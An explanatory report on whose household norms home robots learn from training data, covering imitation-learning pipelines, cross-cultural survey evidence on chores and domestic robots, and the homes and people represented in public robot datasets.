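# Whose household norms do home robots learn?

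## What is a household norm, and how could a robot learn one?

A household norm is a shared expectation in a home about how, when, where or by whom something is done. Machines that do a single chore, such as vacuuming, have been on sale for decades. Several companies now want to sell a robot that does most chores, and they teach it by recording people doing housework and training a model on the recordings. Each recording shows both a skill and somebody's way of living, because anyone who demonstrates how to clear a table has to clear it in some particular way. The robot may therefore pick up norms from homes its buyer has never seen.

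Suppose a family has finished dinner and the robot has to clear up. It must decide whether to keep the rice left in the pot or throw it away, whether to rinse the plates first, and whether to load the dishwasher or fill a basin. It may have to keep some dishes apart from others, and it has to choose a shelf for the clean bowls. Two residents are still at the table, deep in conversation, so the robot must either reach between them for the glasses or wait. If it is unsure, it can ask, but it must decide whether to ask the person who cooked, the oldest person, or whoever is nearest. The robot's default is what it does when nobody in the home has told it otherwise.

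Robots already do a version of this job. *ACT-1* (2025), the start-up Sunday's account of its first robot model, describes a demonstration in which the robot clears glasses, plates and cutlery from a dining table, tips out the food waste, then loads and runs the dishwasher. This takes 68 interactions with 21 objects. The task definition settled two of the family's choices in advance by treating leftovers as waste and having the plates go in the dishwasher.

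### Skills, preferences, conventions and weightier norms

Gripping a wet plate without dropping it is a skill, and every household wants the same result. A preference is something one person likes, whether or not others in the home expect it. If the father wants the bowls on the left and nobody else cares, a robot that puts them on the right breaks no norm, even if it annoys him.

Conventions depend on other people. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2014) gives the example of putting the fork to the left of the plate, which people do because they expect most others to do it. Taking shoes off at the door is similar. The floor stays clean only if nearly everyone complies, and a resident who kept finding the others indoors in their boots would soon stop taking theirs off. Unlike with the fork, though, someone in a hurry gains by breaking the rule.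 When people are tempted to cheat and others enforce the rule with praise and reproach, Bicchieri calls it a social norm. The difference is small for the robot, since either kind of rule can lapse once others stop following it.

A norm with moral or religious weight doesn't lapse that way. Jewish dietary law forbids mixing meat and milk, so many observant families keep two sets of dishes. Bicchieri gives the example of a skullcap, which a very religious person may wear as part of a compact with God, whatever other people wear. An observant resident would likewise keep the dishes apart even when living alone. Mistakes can also be more serious than putting a bowl on the wrong shelf, which wastes ten seconds. If a milk bowl is washed with the meat plates, the family may no longer be able to use it.

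A personal habit and a household norm can look identical on video. Bicchieri's theory, summarised briefly in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, separates empirical expectations, about what people do, from normative ones, about what people think others ought to do. Footage of a woman putting blue bowls in one cupboard and white bowls in another is evidence about what she does. She may be sorting by colour on a whim or following a strict rule, and the footage gives almost no evidence about whether anyone would mind if she did otherwise.

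Some cases are hard to sort even when the residents are there to question. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a humanoid that unloads and reloads a dishwasher over four minutes, lifting the door with its foot when its hands are full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that this is one demonstration, with plastic dishes and no published error rate. The company lists the foot lift under whole-body skill, but in a home where people regard feet as unclean, touching the dishwasher with a foot could break a household norm.

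*The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a test for such cases devised by the psychologist Elliot Turiel. People are asked whether an act would still be wrong in another place, and whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Their judgement counts as moral if they answer yes to both questions and conventional if they answer no to both. Most children can distinguish hitting from wearing pyjamas to school in this way by the age of four. A grandmother who dislikes the robot's foot may well answer that feet don't belong near plates in anybody's kitchen, and that her son's permission changes nothing. Those answers would make the rule moral, even though Turiel tied morality to harm, injustice and rights, and a clean metal foot has harmed no one. Her son may think the foot is no dirtier than the hand.

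Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt raised the general form of this objection, that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral than Turiel's definition allows. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* classes rules about harm and rules about preparing food together as norms, and leaves open whether moral norms are a separate kind. That also seems the safer starting point for a robot's developers, because they would be applying a norm of their own if they sorted the rules into serious and trivial themselves.

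### How a home robot of 2026 works

The leading companies have published similar designs. Developers begin with a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, and train it further until it can also produce movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system from the company Physical Intelligence. It starts from a Google model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and adds a part with 860 million more that produces the movement.

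A planner and a policy then divide the work. The planner turns a broad request into the next small step. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which describes an earlier model, "clean the bedroom" becomes "pick up the pillow". The policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does, carries out the step. In π0.7, it computes fifty small movements, about one second's worth on most of the company's robots, performs the first 15 or 25, and computes again from fresh camera images. Figure adds a third layer that corrects the robot's balance a thousand times a second. After the family dinner, the planner would determine that the rice goes in the bin, and the policy would determine the arm's path there, including whether it passes in front of someone's face.

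Both parts learn largely by imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, or recorded examples of a task being done. A demonstration may come from an operator, who steers a robot remotely, or from a paid recorder, who films chores from their own viewpoint with a head-worn camera (egocentric video). Sunday's demonstrators wear a glove with the same shape and sensors as the robot's hand. Annotators then cut the recordings into short actions and describe each one in words, a step covered in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The planner learns from those descriptions. Training makes the robot more likely to reproduce a recorded action when the scene and request are similar.

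Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* shows how much a robot's behavior depends on the recordings it is trained on. A model that had folded towels and sorted packages learned to load a dishwasher from new data, with no new algorithm. If data alone can teach the chore, it can also determine whether the robot rinses the dishes first.

### Five points where a norm can enter

A home robot can learn a norm from the tasks and homes chosen for its training, the demonstrator's habits, the instruction sheet, and the pre-trained model.

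A company chooses which chores to record and what the name of each chore means. In the π0.7 data, clearing a table means putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues warn that when a robot has always done the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on those recordings will often ignore the instruction and repeat the habit. They tested this by asking for the reverse, with dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub, and π0.7 did far better than earlier models, which struggled. This is good news for residents who tell the robot what they want, and milder requests may be even easier because the test was deliberately absurd. But residents have to know they could ask for something different, and the company's meaning of "clear the table" applies unless they do.

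On the published evidence, engineers seem to have half solved the problem of which homes to train robots in. Physical Intelligence varied the number of places in the training data and found that after about 100 of them, π0.5 did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a model trained in that home. But the score counted things such as the share of objects that reached their proper place, and the experimenters had decided what that place was. The company's account treats the right place for clothes and shoes (the hamper or the closet, not the bed) as common sense, part of understanding the task. A family that leaves its shoes by the front door would consider the closet wrong. So a hundred homes may be enough for a robot to learn to pick up a shoe, but the experiment doesn't show how many it needs to learn where shoes go. Sunday tested its table-clearing robot in Airbnb rentals, which is a fair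 test of whether it can find the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen but a poor test of whether it can learn norms, because the people with views on how to keep that kitchen aren't there.

Demonstrators bring their own habits to the job. Sunday runs its glove recordings through software that removes human details, such as the look of the arm and the wearer's height, until the footage appears to come from the robot. This erases most signs of who the person was but keeps what they did with the rice.

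The instruction sheet contains the rules an operator or paid recorder must follow for the company to accept a recording. A rule such as "scrape all plates into the bin" would override the habits of everyone who follows it. Scoring the recordings afterwards has a similar effect. Ai and colleagues had people rate recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and mark mistakes, including doing the wrong step. When the robot runs, they always set the requested quality to 5 and the mistakes to none. They also note that some details, such as the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt, are hard to put into words. Nearly everyone agrees that dropping the shirt is a mistake, but what counts as a neat fold depends partly on upbringing. The robot attempts whatever the raters gave a 5, regardless of whose home it is in.

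A robot may also pick up norms from its pre-trained model, which has been trained on many pictures of kitchens before the robot enters one. When Physical Intelligence left web data out of π0.5's training, success with unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 74%, while success with familiar ones hardly changed. This test measured whether the robot could recognise and move a named object, so it is only indirect evidence about norms. Still, it suggests that a robot draws on web data when handling objects missing from its demonstrations, such as a clay pot that no demonstrator ever handled. π0.7 can also take guidance from a separate image model, trained partly on web pictures, that generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A picture of a bowl on a shelf has to show a particular shelf, so the image model could influence where the robot puts the bowl.

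Tracing a habit back through all this is hard even for the people who built the system. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model made a reasonable attempt at using an air fryer, a task nobody had set out to teach it. After a long search for the source, the company found two air fryer episodes in its own recordings and some footage in an open dataset. It thought the rest probably came from a mix of other robot data and web training. A tendency to throw away rice would be harder to trace, because it is harder to search for than an air fryer.

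### Whose culture is "our culture"?

At an Nvidia conference in 2025, Bernt Børnich, who heads the robot maker 1X, argued that AI "aligned with our culture" needs data from living and learning among people (McKay, *1X Announces Home Trials for NEO Gamma Humanoid Robots*). He invited early adopters to take the company's humanoid robot, NEO, home and help teach it how to behave.

Many norms are unwritten, and people enforce them with a correction, a remark or a look, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes. Someone paid to record themselves washing up alone gets no such reactions. A robot in a family kitchen would at least be present when someone objects. It is less clear whether the robot would learn from the objection, because imitation learning copies what the demonstrator did, and other people's reactions have no effect unless someone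 designs the training to use them.

The word "our" is harder to pin down. On an NVIDIA podcast, Børnich gave the examples of being careful around a pet and holding a door for an elderly person. Few households would object to either, so it hardly matters whose culture they come from. Culture matters much more for the rice, the bowls and the interrupted conversation. Under the terms in *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), NEO will first live among people who can pay $20,000 or a monthly fee, mostly in the United States. A 1X employee guides the robot through chores it doesn't know, so a recording made in a customer's home may show the employee's habits instead of the customer's. Børnich does want variety. In Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, he said that a robot should ideally see all the coffee cups in the world, and that if 1X succeeds, most people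 with the income to run a car will also have a robot by 2027. That group is far larger than the early adopters, but it still leaves out a large part of the world's households. Their omission would matter little to them if they cleared the table in much the same way as the households that were included.

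## How much do household norms differ between and within societies?

Some household norms vary more than others. Some differ between countries, others between religions or next-door neighbours. The evidence is uneven. Statistics offices measure who does the housework, and pollsters have asked Americans several times whether they take their shoes off at home, but figures on what people do with leftover rice are hard to find.

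### Cleanliness and purity

The anthropologist Mary Douglas, in *Purity and Danger* (1966), treated dirt as matter out of place. In one of her examples, shoes that aren't dirty in themselves become dirty on the dining table. If she is right, a robot deciding what to clean has to know where each household thinks things belong, as well as detect germs and crumbs. Raw chicken on a salad board is a hazard in any culture, but much housework deals with harmless things in the wrong place.

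Taking shoes off at the door is the household norm with the best polling. It is customary in much of Asia, according to Popular Science, while American practice varies. Nearly two in three American adults took their shoes off at home in 2023, according to CBS News' *Most Americans are "shoes off" at home*. In YouGov's *A third of hosts who always take off their own shoes*, only 31% always do so, but 87% do so at least now and then.

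The answers about guests better distinguish a preference from a household norm. Only 26% of the Americans who always take off their own shoes expect visitors to do the same. In another YouGov poll, 59% of adults said guests should do whatever they find most comfortable. Many Americans, then, treat going without shoes at home as a preference that visitors may ignore, while others treat it as a house rule. In the earlier poll, the answers varied more by age than by region. Among millennials, 64% asked guests to remove their shoes at least sometimes, compared with just over a third of people aged 55 and over. The figures were 61% in the Midwest and roughly 42% in the South.

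Nearly everyone in the CBS poll, whatever their own habit, thought it reasonable for a host to ask guests to take off their shoes. A robot that rolls in from the balcony can bring in dirt just as shoes do, so very few people would probably be annoyed if it cleaned its wheels at the door.

Rules about separate vessels are harder for a robot to follow, because it can't err on the side of caution until it knows which dishes to separate. Religion alone doesn't reliably predict whether a household follows such rules. Pew Research Center surveys found that 17% of American Jews kept kosher at home in 2020, compared with 63% of Israeli Jews a few years earlier. Among Orthodox American Jews the figure was 95%. Knowing the country would help, and knowing how observant the family was would help far more, but a robot can't easily tell either from a camera image.

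People wash dishes by hand in quite different ways. Rainer Stamminger and colleagues at the University of Bonn had 113 people from several European countries wash the same load of 12 place settings in a laboratory. The Germans used 46 litres of water on average, and the Spanish and Portuguese used 170. These averages are rough because each national group was small. People from the same country also differed widely. Some filled a basin and others left the tap running throughout.

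### Equipment

Dishwashers are common in American kitchens and rare in Indian ones, so the equipment in a home can determine how a robot washes dishes, whatever the family prefers. Even families that own a dishwasher differ in how they use it. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that 80 million American homes, about two-thirds of the total, had a dishwasher in 2015, and that a fifth of those homes never ran it that year. Some families use theirs as a drying rack, so a robot that assumed they washed dishes in it could put dirty plates in with clean ones.

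Equipment also changes what people expect. The sociologist Elizabeth Shove argued in *Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience* (2003) that appliances raise standards as well as saving work. British households came to wash their clothes at lower temperatures but more often, so their idea of a clean shirt changed as washing machines did. Tumble dryers are standard in American homes, while many well-off families in southern Europe hang their washing outside, which some American homeowners' associations forbid. Income limits what a family can buy, but families with the same income may still disagree about whether a washing line looks homey or shabby.

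### Use of space

In homes where people eat sitting on the floor, the table is low and the robot may have to cross the mat they sit on to reach the plates. If nobody wears shoes on that mat, the family may not want the robot's wheels on it either.

Homes also differ in how many people share them. The average Indian household had about 4.6 members in 2015, and the average American one had 2.5 in 2020. More than a quarter of Indian households had six or more members, compared with fewer than 4% of American ones. Sleeping arrangements differ even more. The psychologist Jodi Mindell and colleagues surveyed parents of about 29,000 infants and toddlers in 2010 and found that the share who slept in the same bed as their child ranged from 6% in New Zealand to 83% in Vietnam. A robot that puts laundry away in the parents' bedroom during the evening would wake a child only in homes where the child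 sleeps there.

Even people who share a home can see it differently. In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles filmed and photographed the homes of 32 local middle-class families with two working parents. Darby Saxbe and Rena Repetti, two psychologists on the project, analysed home tours given by the husbands and wives. Wives who talked more about clutter and unfinished jobs had a flatter daily pattern of the stress hormone cortisol, which tends to go with poorer health. Saxbe and Repetti didn't find the same link among the husbands. A robot that learns how tidy a family likes its living room might therefore be learning only one parent's preference.

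### Who does the work

Among household norms, official statistics best document who does the housework. For its *Time Use Survey (TUS)* (2025), India's statistics ministry, MoSPI, asked 454,192 people aged six and over how they had spent the previous day. On a given day in 2024, 81.5% of women and girls did unpaid domestic work, compared with 27.1% of men and boys. Including those who did none, women and girls averaged nearly four hours a day and men and boys about 25 minutes. People who did such work spent about as long on it in urban areas (232 minutes a day) as in rural ones (241 minutes).

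In the United States the ratio is about two to one rather than ten to one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* puts housework, cooking and kitchen cleanup together at about 103 minutes a day for women and 49 for men in 2025. The two surveys cover different ages and define housework differently, but that can hardly explain such a large difference between the ratios. The ratio is also about two to one for kitchen cleanup, which 33.5% of women and 16.1% of men do on a given day. The gap is wider for laundry, at 23.9% of women and 8.4% of men.

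Averages like these depend heavily on what counts as housework. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) includes gardening and car repairs in household activities, and 87% of women and 75% of men did at least one such activity on an average day. People aged 15 to 19 spent 43 minutes a day on household activities, while those aged 65 and over spent 2.7 hours. Some of that difference may be a change between generations, but teenagers also tend to live with parents who do the work for them.

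Women and girls worldwide spend 2.5 times as many hours a day on unpaid care work as men, according to a UN Women estimate quoted in Changemakr Asia's *Unpaid Care Keeps 708 Million Women Out of the Workforce*. Data2X's *Time Use Data Shape Better Policies* puts married men's unpaid work at an average of about 13 hours a week, with higher figures in richer countries, while the total time spent on domestic work varies only slightly.

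Time diaries, like video footage, can't show whether someone is following a norm or a habit. A woman may wash up every night because her family expects it or because her husband works late. In many homes, someone who lives elsewhere does the washing up. The International Labour Organization counted about 76 million domestic workers worldwide in a 2021 report, roughly three-quarters of them women. A cleaner may know which cloth is for the counter without having had any say in that rule.

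### When help becomes intrusion

People who build smart-home products already run into this problem. In *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who had worked on such products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, mostly for the Indian and British markets. Interviewees said the same behaviour could come across as care in one setting and interference in another. One recalled an assistant that became pushy over successive releases although nothing had technically broken. Another had learned to treat a user's long silence as a sign of discomfort.

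These are developers' impressions of residents, whom the researchers didn't interview. Vishwarupe and colleagues also draw on earlier literature, not their interviews, to contrast collectivist societies, where unprompted help may seem attentive, with individualist ones, where it may seem invasive.

For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), Li, Milani and colleagues surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China online about how domestic robots behave. In one scenario, which resembles the family dinner, the host and guests are talking when a robot overhears that a guest may be allergic to a dish about to be served. Participants rated each of the robot's possible responses from 1 to 7.

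Both groups thought the robot should quietly tell only the host, but they disagreed about the alternatives. Americans rated "take no action" 1.66 on average, while Chinese participants rated it 4.21. For interrupting the whole table, the averages were 4.49 and 3.56 respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that the large gap over doing nothing reflects attitudes to food allergies, which are less common and taken less seriously in Asia. If so, the two groups may have fairly similar table manners but different beliefs about danger, and a developer would be wrong to conclude that Chinese families value silence above a guest's safety.

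Other scenarios produced smaller gaps. If a fire broke out or a pipe burst while the owner was in the bathroom, Americans leaned towards the robot entering without knocking (5.35, against 4.32 for knocking first), while Chinese participants leaned slightly towards knocking (4.79, against 4.56). When the robot was ordering groceries and didn't know how to pay, both groups preferred it to ask rather than search the purchase history, the Americans more strongly.

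Comparisons of the United States with China and with South Korea point in opposite directions on how much autonomy people want robots to have. Li and colleagues concluded that Chinese participants allowed robots more room to make decisions, while Americans tended to see them as machines that should follow rules and their owners' commands. In *Cultural Design of Domestic Robots*, Lee, Sung and Sabanovic (2012) asked 20 Koreans and 20 Americans to design an ideal home robot. Both groups mainly wanted it to clean and cook. Several Koreans limited its speech to brief answers and status reports, and some drew buttons or remote controls. The Americans generally wanted it to act on its own, and five wanted it to learn their habits and preferences.

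Findings from Korea may not apply to China, and 20 people are too few to represent either country. The Americans also made collages from magazines, some of them about technology, while the Koreans drew, so the materials may have influenced the designs. The larger problem is that "autonomy" covers too many different acts. Someone may be happy for the robot to look up a payment method without asking but still want it to keep quiet at dinner.

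Research on care robots has found more agreement. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four robots to 298 people with health care experience, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or helped people walk. Both groups rated all four robots well on an ethics scale, which included whether the robot was acceptable to the participant's family and culture. Country group accounted for no more than 5% of the variation on any measure, and the type of robot for less than 2%.

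Mexicans and Chileans liked the hospital robots they saw on video slightly more than Americans did, but were less likely to expect to use one. Londoño and colleagues suggest that cost is one reason, since these participants often brought up price and unequal access. This is weak evidence about home robots, but it is a reason not to assume that early adopters come from the cultures most comfortable with robots. They may simply be the people who can afford them.

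### Is country the right unit?

Much of the research equates culture with nationality. In a scoping review, Conti (2025) found this assumption in the studies examined. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri (2021) object that it ignores subcultures and change over time, leaves out refugees and stateless people, and confuses culture with politics and economics.

In the US–China survey, country accounted for 39% of the variation in people's ratings of doing nothing about the allergy. For the other responses on which Li and colleagues report a national difference, it accounted for between 1.5% and 10%. Most of the variation was therefore among people from the same country. Some of that is noise, and some arose because participants read different versions of each scenario. In the bathroom emergency, for instance, whether there was a fire or a burst pipe affected support for barging in more than nationality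 did.

Even the small figures may overstate the effect of nationality. The Chinese participants were about ten years younger on average than the Americans, and more of them were women. Li and colleagues also reported only the most informative findings, from six of 15 scenarios, so the other nine may have shown smaller differences.

Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021), in *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, gave 57 British and 58 Chinese participants a questionnaire about their values. It covered collectivism, meaning loyalty to one's group and its norms and a liking for harmony. Participants then played an online ball-tossing game with two computer-controlled players, one presented as a man and the other as the humanoid robot iCub. More collectivist participants threw the ball to the robot more often, whichever country they came from.

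The title slightly overstates the results. Nationality still affected how close people thought the human and the robot players were. Chinese participants who attributed more of a mind to robots also threw to iCub less often, while British participants showed no such pattern. The game was also very different from housework. Players had half a second to choose, and the researchers discarded 43% of the trials because the responses came too fast to count as reactions. All the participants were fluent in English and used the same recruitment website, which may have made the two groups more alike than their countries are. The experiment is a good reason to measure people's values instead of inferring them from nationality, but it can't show that values predict household habits such as where people keep their bowls.

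The evidence suggests that different norms have different predictors, which makes it hard to set a robot's defaults by country. Country and income are good predictors of whether a home has a dishwasher, and country is a good predictor of who washes up. Religious observance best predicts whether a household keeps separate dishes. Age helps predict what American hosts ask of their guests. A robot would probably have to look in the cupboard to learn how a household stores its bowls.

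### What would change at the dinner table

The size of a difference in a survey is a poor guide to how much it matters for a robot's choices when clearing up after dinner. The table applies the evidence to those choices. The entries on rice, rinsing and shelves are judgements, since the surveys don't cover those topics.

| The robot's choice | What the answer mainly depends on | Does the right action change? | Can the robot see the answer? |
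|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or throw away the rice | The household, and how much is left | Yes | Rarely |
| Rinse the plates first | The machine and the household | Yes, but a mistake costs little | Rarely |
| Use the dishwasher or a basin | Equipment, then habit | Yes | Usually |
| Keep some dishes apart | Religious observance | Yes, and a mistake can be serious | Rarely |
| Choose a shelf for the bowls | The household | Yes | Usually, by opening the cupboards |
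| Warn about a guest's allergy | How dangerous people think it is | Not between the US and China, where both groups preferred telling the host quietly | Not applicable |

India's division of household labour is among the largest national differences recorded here. It affects who can tell a robot which shelf the bowls go on, though it wouldn't change the shelf itself. The person who knows may not be the person others think the robot should obey. Families that keep meat and milk dishes apart are a small minority in most countries, so a national average would barely reflect them, and a robot that followed the majority would handle their dishes incorrectly.

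The two residents who are still talking are an easier case. Nothing in these surveys suggests that people anywhere want a robot to reach between them while they are talking. Waiting for a pause before reaching for the glasses would probably be right in most homes, and where it isn't, the delay is only about a minute.

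## Which homes and people appear in public robot datasets?

Researchers publish some of the recordings that robots learn from, and these are also used to train new commercial robots. In *RLDX-1 Technical Report*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) list large public datasets as one of three sources of training data for a humanoid's model, alongside their own recordings and synthetic video. Outsiders can count the homes and people in public recordings, and can usually find out how many kitchens or rooms a dataset covers. It is much harder to find out whether those people are rich, live with their grandparents or keep meat and milk dishes apart.

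Until recently, robot datasets contained very few homes. *On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023) compared nine earlier datasets, seven of which listed no homes. In an early exception, *Robot Learning in Homes*, Gupta, Murali and colleagues (2018) collected about 28,000 attempts at grasping objects in six homes. They argued that laboratories, with their white tablecloths and green backgrounds, weren't the real world. But the researchers scattered the objects themselves, and the robot moved about at random, trying to grasp them. The data therefore show real floors and lighting, but not how the residents kept house.

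### The main datasets

Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS-100 are the best-known collections of egocentric video. Ego4D covers daily life in general, while EPIC-KITCHENS-100 shows people cooking in their own kitchens. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) pools egocentric video from universities and companies. Shafiullah and colleagues made Homes of New York with a $25 grabbing stick and an iPhone, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used hand-held grippers in *RDT2*. In DROID, operators steer a robot arm, while AgiBot World comes from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, whose operators steer humanoids.

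*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest dataset, collected by the San Francisco company Hub Labs. The table's hours, places and numbers of people for Ego4D, EPIC-KITCHENS-100 and DROID come from the paper's comparison of its dataset with earlier ones.

| Dataset | Hours | Homes or scenes | People | Where | Background reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 74 locations | 931 | 9 countries | Age, gender, occupation |
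| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 45 kitchens | 37 | 4 cities | Nationalities, in the first release |
| DROID | 350 | 564 scenes in 52 buildings | 50 | North America, Asia, Europe | Type of scene |
| Homes of New York | 13 | 216 scenes in 22 homes | Volunteers | New York City | None |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 240 scenes | 2,087 | University labs and companies worldwide | Identity logged in the university part |
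| AgiBot World | 2,976 | About 100 scenes, mostly at one site | Operators of about 100 robots | China | Type of setting |
| RDT2 | About 10,000 | More than 100 "homes" | Partly paid crowds | Not stated | None |
| HubEgo-100K | 10,124 | 15,548 environments | 12,227 | Removed before release | None |

None of these entries gives household income or lists who else lives in the home. EPIC-KITCHENS comes closest to recording culture. Its first release had 32 participants of ten nationalities, and it describes their cooking styles as very different. But nationality is a weak guide to many household norms, and 32 people can't represent ten countries. Ego4D acknowledges that its camera wearers mostly lived in cities or college towns.

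Researchers don't seem to compare datasets on these points either. Amirian and colleagues' comparison covers hours, cameras, settings, sensors, people and licences. *EgoLive* (2026), which presents a dataset from the Chinese retailer JD, compares resolution, frame rate and depth sensing. Shafiullah and colleagues do count homes, but none of the three comparisons shows whether a dataset includes poorer families or larger households.

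### What "diversity" measures

In these papers, diversity means variety in places, objects, tasks and the people recording. Researchers want it mainly because it helps robots cope with unfamiliar rooms. Amirian and colleagues measure it most carefully, by counting the contributors and calculating how evenly the hours are spread among them. They use the entropy *H*, which is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all contributors, where *p* is each contributor's share of the hours. The number of equally active contributors who would produce the same entropy is *e*<sup>*H*</sup>. By this measure, the 12,227 contributors are equivalent to 5,666 equally active ones, since many recorded only a few minutes.

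Amirian and colleagues define an environment as one contributor in one type of setting, so the number of environments can differ from the number of homes. Two flatmates who film the same kitchen count as two environments, while someone who films in their two homes counts as one.

The same formula could measure the variety of household norms, or at least of habits. Suppose 100 people each film an hour in their own kitchens, and 90 throw away the leftover rice while 10 keep it. The effective number of contributors is 100, but the effective number of ways of treating leftover rice is only about 1.4. Doing this calculation for HubEgo-100K would require watching the videos, because its labels cover the type of action, difficulty and setting, but not what a household does with its leftovers.

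EgoVerse also considers variety among demonstrators, but focuses on how they move. It reports consistent differences in timing, coordination and hand paths, even among people following identical instructions. In the university part of the dataset, everyone who folds a T-shirt folds it in three, so the recordings show many people following the same household convention. EgoLive measures diversity by counting the different words in video captions and comparing image features. These measures would capture the presence of a rice cooker but not a family rule about who washes it.

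Asking for variety can even hide a household norm. Liu and colleagues encouraged recorders to vary their objects, containers and strategies. One sample instruction was to spend 30 minutes putting utensils, cookware and condiments in their "proper locations", using many storage positions. This is sensible for teaching a robot to open different cupboards, but it gives a recorder who normally keeps all the spoons in one drawer a reason to use three.

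### Homes with nobody living in them

RDT2 also shows why the number of homes can mislead. Liu and colleagues describe more than 100 real household environments, but their appendix lists showrooms, mock-up apartments and nursing homes as well as private homes, which it calls a significant component. They recorded further demonstrations at a facility with 50 workstations. In a private home, the proper place for a pan may well be where the family keeps it. In a mock-up apartment, the staff or the recorder decides where it goes, and in a nursing home its place may depend more on the institution's rules than on the residents'.

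AgiBot World relies even more on purpose-built settings. AgiBot recorded most of it at a site of about 4,000 square metres that imitates homes, restaurants, shops and offices. A robot can learn to open a fridge there, but the site has no residents to object if it puts the milk on the wrong shelf.

The labels "laboratory" and "real-world" don't reliably show whether a dataset was filmed in homes. The EgoLive paper classes the HOI4D dataset as laboratory, but Amirian and colleagues list it as covering 610 indoor rooms. The EgoLive paper also classes Egocentric-10K as real-world, but it was filmed in factories. The ratio of people to places is sometimes more informative. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 has more kitchens than participants, as one would expect if people filmed at home. EgoVerse has nearly nine demonstrators per scene, so most of them can't have been the only person filming in their own home.

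Its university part is smaller and more controlled. Each laboratory used one to eight demonstrators for six shared tasks, including placing a cup on a saucer and sorting utensils, in a workspace of about 40 by 60 centimetres. These recordings are useful for comparing robots between universities but are poor evidence about where people keep their cups or whether they use saucers.

Paid crowdsourcing brings in people whom university researchers might never meet, but it selects people in other ways. HubEgo-100K's contributors needed a suitable phone, and 95.3% of the hours come from Apple devices, although most of the world's phones run Android. The recording app may explain some of this, so the contributors aren't necessarily well off, but they aren't a cross-section of phone owners. JD recruited operators for EgoLive, which includes professional home services. A professional cleaner may follow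 a client's or an employer's standards on camera and different ones at home.

HubEgo-100K also mostly records work other than housework. Only 17.4% of its hours, roughly 1,760, fall in the household setting. Another 26.9% show trades practised in homes, such as sewing at a home worktable or repairs at a client's house. The daily chores category, which covers making the bed, sweeping, taking out the rubbish and feeding pets, totals about 11 hours from at most 119 people. Dish handling accounts for 60 hours across all settings. This isn't a flaw in the dataset, since the company set out to record skilled work, but it would be a mistake to count all 12,227 contributors as examples of how people run a home.

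### How privacy protection hides households

Hub Labs removes location, sound, device identifiers and contributors' identities before release, and the dataset's documentation lists no demographic attributes. This protects contributors' privacy, because a video of someone's living room is much more revealing when it comes with their city, age and income.

The privacy protection also limits what an auditor can check. Because each contributor has a pseudonym, an outsider can confirm that nobody supplied more than 0.22% of the hours, but can't tell whether most contributors live in India or the United States, or how many are women. Guessing the country from plug sockets and food packets would be unreliable and would partly undo the protection.

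Publishing totals separately from the videos would avoid much of this problem. Ego4D reports totals for age, gender and occupation. Hub Labs could presumably publish hours by country, since it says it deliberately removed the location data. Dataset publishers would have to ask contributors about income and household size, and merge small groups so that nobody could identify the only large family in a town.

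Privacy filters also remove other residents, which matters more for norms than the missing statistics do. Hub Labs cuts segments that show children, other people's faces, or care tasks performed on another person. Shafiullah and colleagues likewise discarded videos that showed anyone's face. HubEgo-100K's category for human interaction and handing things over contains about six minutes of video out of more than 10,000 hours.

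These cuts would remove most of the footage of the family still talking at the dinner table. A robot could learn from the remaining footage how to lift the glasses, but hardly anything about whether to wait until they finish talking.

### Whose wishes chose the tasks?

Researchers and companies chose most of the tasks in these datasets, largely based on what robots could do. Shafiullah and colleagues asked volunteers to film doors, drawers, switches and objects being moved. They also let people do whatever they liked with the stick, which may have captured a few habits. Punamiya and colleagues limited their tasks to ones that a typical two-armed mobile robot could manage.

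*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a set of 1,000 household activities for testing robots in simulation, instead asked the public what they wanted help with. Its initial list combined 540 activities from American, European and multinational time-use surveys with ideas from the titles of more than 180,000 articles on the how-to website WikiHow. The list shown to respondents left out activities that the simulator couldn't handle, such as steaming clothes, because of the physics, and sweetening food, because it depends on senses other than sight. It also left out anything involving other people or live animals, so respondents couldn't ask for help with serving guests or feeding the dog.

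That left 2,090 activities. Respondents rated them in batches of 50, from 1 to 10, by how much they wanted a robot to do each one for them. Each activity received 50 ratings, and the averages ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. The survey measured which activities each person wanted a robot to do, but not how they wanted them done or whether others in the home agreed.

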